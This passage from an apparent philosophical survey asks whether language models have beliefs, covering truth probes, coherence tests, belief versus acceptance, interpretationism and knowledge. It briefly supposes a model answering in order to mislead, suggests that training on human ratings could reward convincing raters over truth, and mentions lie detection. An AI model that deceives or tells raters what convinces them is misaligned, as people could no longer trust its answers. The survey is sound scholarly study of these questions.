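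A probe can pass the check and still contain no information about cities. For example, a probe that gives 0.5 to every simple sentence and every negation, and 0.25 to every conjunction of two simple sentences, breaks none of these laws.

A violation can come from the probe instead of the model. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that calibrated probe probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but it treats them as estimates of how well a model's representations support a sentence, not as direct observations of the model's degrees of belief. Training a second probe on different examples can help locate the fault. If both probes break the laws on the same sentences, and the model's own answers to those sentences also conflict, the incoherence probably lies in the model.

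### Models tested against the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads. (Each layer has several heads, which carry different information from one token to another.)

In large models, the probes separated true from false well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, was only moderate. The results for single attention heads were particularly encouraging.

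Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. The results support this conclusion, which depends on the account of belief, better than the claim that models have beliefs. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness could accept every measurement and still deny that models have beliefs.

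The result on uniformity is open to a simpler explanation. Imagine a model that keeps separate records of truth for cities and numbers:

| Sentence | Activation (*a*₁, *a*₂) | *a*₁ + *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (1, 0) | 1 |
| False, about a city | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| True, about a number | (0, 1) | 1 |
| False, about a number | (0, −1) | −1 |

If a model records truths about cities in one dimension and truths about numbers in another, a probe trained on both subjects can learn the direction (1, 1), which separates true from false perfectly in each. Steering along this direction would also affect answers on both subjects. But the direction only combines two unrelated ones, and it wouldn't work for chemistry if the model recorded chemical truths in a third dimension. A probe trained on cities alone would learn the direction (1, 0) and give every sentence about numbers the same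 score. Success on a subject left out of training is therefore stronger evidence of a general truth direction than consistency after training on varied data.

The moderate coherence matters more for the conclusion about belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set no minimum level of coherence, and people are not perfectly coherent either. But the philosopher Donald Davidson held that attitudes count as beliefs only if they form a largely coherent system. On his view, moderate coherence might leave open whether a model has any beliefs, however accurate the probes are.

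### Reading attitudes from mechanisms

Chalmers argues that researchers could in principle work out an AI system's attitudes from its internal workings. On most theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about an AI system. If they also had a complete theory of how such facts determine attitudes, they could infer the system's attitudes from those facts and relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers's goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win.

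Nobody has a complete theory. Chalmers acknowledges this but thinks partial theories are feasible for some systems and some attitudes.

He also explains why current probes fall well short of a thought log. Training a probe requires examples whose truth researchers already know, and a standard probe covers only the property it was trained on. Some researchers have partly overcome the second limit by combining probes for names, for countries, and for which name goes with which country, which together can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Researchers have probes for belief-like states but no obvious equivalent for goals, because they have no independent record of a model's goals to use as labels.

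Probes also miss beliefs that are not active. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would store such standing beliefs in its weights, while its activations would encode the judgements it is making at the time. A truth probe reads activations, so at best it detects a judgement about the sentence the model is processing. It does not test whether the model would make the same judgement in another context.

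### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal evidence of this kind can't identify beliefs without studies of behaviour. They start from the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purposes of action. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. The argument runs:

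1. Accepted propositions can guide behaviour, fit together and occur across many subjects, so many representations could meet the criteria for belief and for acceptance alike.
2. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.
3. Telling them apart therefore requires changing the evidence and the stakes and observing the results.
4. Current probing methods are too coarse to do this, so researchers need to observe behaviour in many different situations.

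Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on electric fish. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to electric signals that reach the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that prey produce much narrower signals. When the scientists applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

The best reply is that the third step requires researchers to vary the situation but doesn't require them to measure behaviour. They can run a probe in every situation too. For example, a model could read a description of a mushroom and then the sentence "This mushroom is edible":

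| Change to the prompt | If the probe reads belief | If it reads acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plans to eat the mushroom, not photograph it | score stays the same | score falls |
| An expert identifies the mushroom as poisonous | score falls | score falls |

Friedman and Duede accept that someone might design a suitable dataset, though they consider this a research task in itself. Behaviour would still matter, because if the probe's score doesn't change when the stakes rise, it may be that the stakes didn't affect the model at all. If the model's advice becomes more cautious while the score stays the same, that is good evidence that the probe measures something closer to belief.

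Behaviour can also mislead. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but asserting it is absurd because asserting something implies that one believes it. The models' answers largely reflected this. The models also accepted the sentence far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet (by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned first).

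The models had apparently learned a fact about a type of sentence without working out what the speaker believed, though their answers look like an understanding of how assertion depends on belief. When the researchers asked the models what they themselves would say in various states of belief and evidence, the answers didn't match what they inferred about other speakers. In their written reasoning, the models often applied a known rule about such sentences, and some usually named the philosopher G. E. Moore, who described the paradox.

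### Behavioural coherence and interpretation

Some philosophers think that whether a system has beliefs depends only on its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes this position, interpretationism, as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour. Its supporters argue that people attribute beliefs to explain what others do, so a system whose behaviour is best explained this way needs nothing more to have beliefs. On this view, a model could have accurate internal representations but no beliefs if its behaviour were too disorganised. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world, but consider the evidence on beliefs and desires inconclusive.

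Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict many of a model's responses. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for three probability judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

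Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. For example, a model might have to say yes if the probability of disease exceeds 20%, decide whether to take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, or treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. In all three versions, yes is the better answer when the probability is above 20%.

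Smolin and Wilder linked each decision to the degree of belief *z* by the formula:

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here *p*_j is the probability that the model answers yes on decision *j*, and α_j and β_j are constants fitted to that decision. Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. Without some restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour, so a good fit would be no evidence of belief.

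They then estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions stayed accurate for versions of a decision, and whole subject areas, that were not used to fit the formula. Less capable models were much harder to predict and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions.

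Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful concept for predicting the behaviour of capable models, but they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models have beliefs. The sceptic can point to a simple program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and compares the result with each threshold, which would pass the medical part of the test perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that the program does nothing else, while the models were coherent in three unrelated areas. But belief then depends on how wide a range of behaviour is coherent, and nobody has established how wide that range needs to be.

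It is also unclear how far a belief measured in one run belongs to the model in general rather than to that run. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers typically depended on which passage preceded them.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies an older objection to interpretationism, from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Davidson, to Chalmers's thought log. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit all the evidence equally well, and a log would then partly reflect the interpreter's choices. For example, a model that answers YES to "Is Paris in France?" may believe that it is and want to be truthful, or believe that it isn't and want to mislead.

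More evidence can rule out some interpretations. If the model also books a traveller to Paris on a train that stays within France, the second interpretation can explain the booking only by adding more odd beliefs or desires. The philosopher David Lewis allowed interpreters to use every physical fact about a person, and researchers can similarly use a model's activations. If a state carries the information that Paris is in France, and the answer depends on that state in the same way whether or not the model has a reason to deceive, the first interpretation is much more plausible. More than one interpretation may still fit the evidence, but the choice between them matters only if they predict different behaviour or call for different responses from developers.

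### Tracks in the snow

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) considers it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they answer many questions correctly. The argument is that correct answers show knowledge, and whoever knows something also believes it. But people can learn from a model without the model knowing what they learn, just as they can learn which animals passed by from tracks in the snow. The snow carries information about the animals but doesn't know anything about them.

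Goldstein and Levinstein describe two definitions of the information a state carries. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make it more probable. Tracks in fresh snow can meet either definition, though snow doesn't believe or know anything. A successful probe is good evidence that an activation meets the weaker definition, but decodability alone doesn't show that the model has beliefs or knowledge.

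Hofweber and colleagues think that a language model might represent the world accurately without having beliefs. A belief is defective simply because it is false, but imagining that you are a chef when you aren't is not a mistake. They argue that a model's training sets the standard for whether its internal states are defective. If a model is trained only to predict text, the standard is whether its states improve its predictions, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs, but that further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for its states.

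Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution is a problem for this argument, because truth is the standard for human beliefs even though reproduction drove their evolution. A part can have a narrower function than the process that produced it, as the heart's function is to pump blood. Training on text might similarly select some states because they track the truth, which helps with prediction. The proposed remedy may also fail, because human raters reward answers that seem truthful to them, so this training could make convincing the raters the standard instead.

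If a model has beliefs, then on the traditional account they count as knowledge when they are also true and well supported, though philosophers disagree about the exact conditions.

Whether a model's belief is true depends on the world as well as the model. A frozen model that represents a certain person as president will produce the same activations for the same text after that person leaves office. The belief was knowledge before the change, if it was well supported, but is false afterwards. A decoder that uses only activations could not detect the difference, so a researcher who reports that a model "knows" something is also relying on their own knowledge of the facts.

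Requiring support excludes lucky guesses. Suppose developers take 100 cities in 100 different countries, shuffle the countries at random and train a model on the results. On average, one city will end up with its correct country. If that city is Lima, the model may represent "Lima is in Peru" as true and use this to answer correctly. But it doesn't know where Lima is, because its belief is correct only by chance.

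Reliability is one candidate for support. Researchers can estimate it from how often beliefs formed in the same way are true, which is about 1% of the time for the shuffled cities. The standard is easy to apply, but the result depends on which beliefs count as formed in the same way. A model might be reliable about capitals and unreliable about villages, and a question about a small town could be grouped with either.

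Another possible requirement is that the belief depends on the fact. If Lima were in Chile, ordinary books and websites would place it there, and a model trained on them would probably have learned that instead. The shuffled text would have been the same. To test part of this requirement, researchers can invent a fact, train two copies of a model on reports of different versions of it, and check whether each copy's representation matches the reports it was trained on. This tests whether the model learns from its sources, but not whether the sources depend on the facts, since that depends on the people who write them.

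Belief may also require the ability to respond to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that believers are obliged to revise a belief when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody can be obliged to do something they are unable to do. A system that can't revise its states would then have no beliefs, and therefore no knowledge. A deployed model's weights are usually frozen, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models adapt to evidence within a conversation, so their current judgements can meet Helton's condition even if what is stored in the weights cannot.

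### Belief-like states

Many researchers avoid these disputes by making weaker claims. Herrmann and Levinstein refer to "belief-like" representations, and Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes" that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has such attitudes in his sense, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a target of 70.

This vocabulary leaves open whether models have minds, and some purposes don't require an answer. To catch lies, for example, a developer could look for statements that conflict with a belief-like state, as long as the state meets the four criteria reasonably well in the situations being monitored. If the detector worked, it would flag the same transcripts whether or not the state was a belief.

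Calling a state "belief-like" doesn't solve the empirical problems, because the state could still be acceptance or could track something other than truth. A thermostat also fits Chalmers's broader category, so the label is not very informative until researchers specify which criteria a state meets and how well. The harm a mistake could cause may justify acting on weak evidence of such a state, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

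Chalmers suspects that part of the dispute is verbal, because the word "belief" covers several notions, and a model may satisfy only some of them. The rest of the dispute is harder to avoid when the mental state matters for its own sake. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important account, whether something can be harmed depends on whether it has desires that can go unsatisfied. Showing that a model has desire-like states would not settle whether it can be harmed, since a thermostat has such states too.
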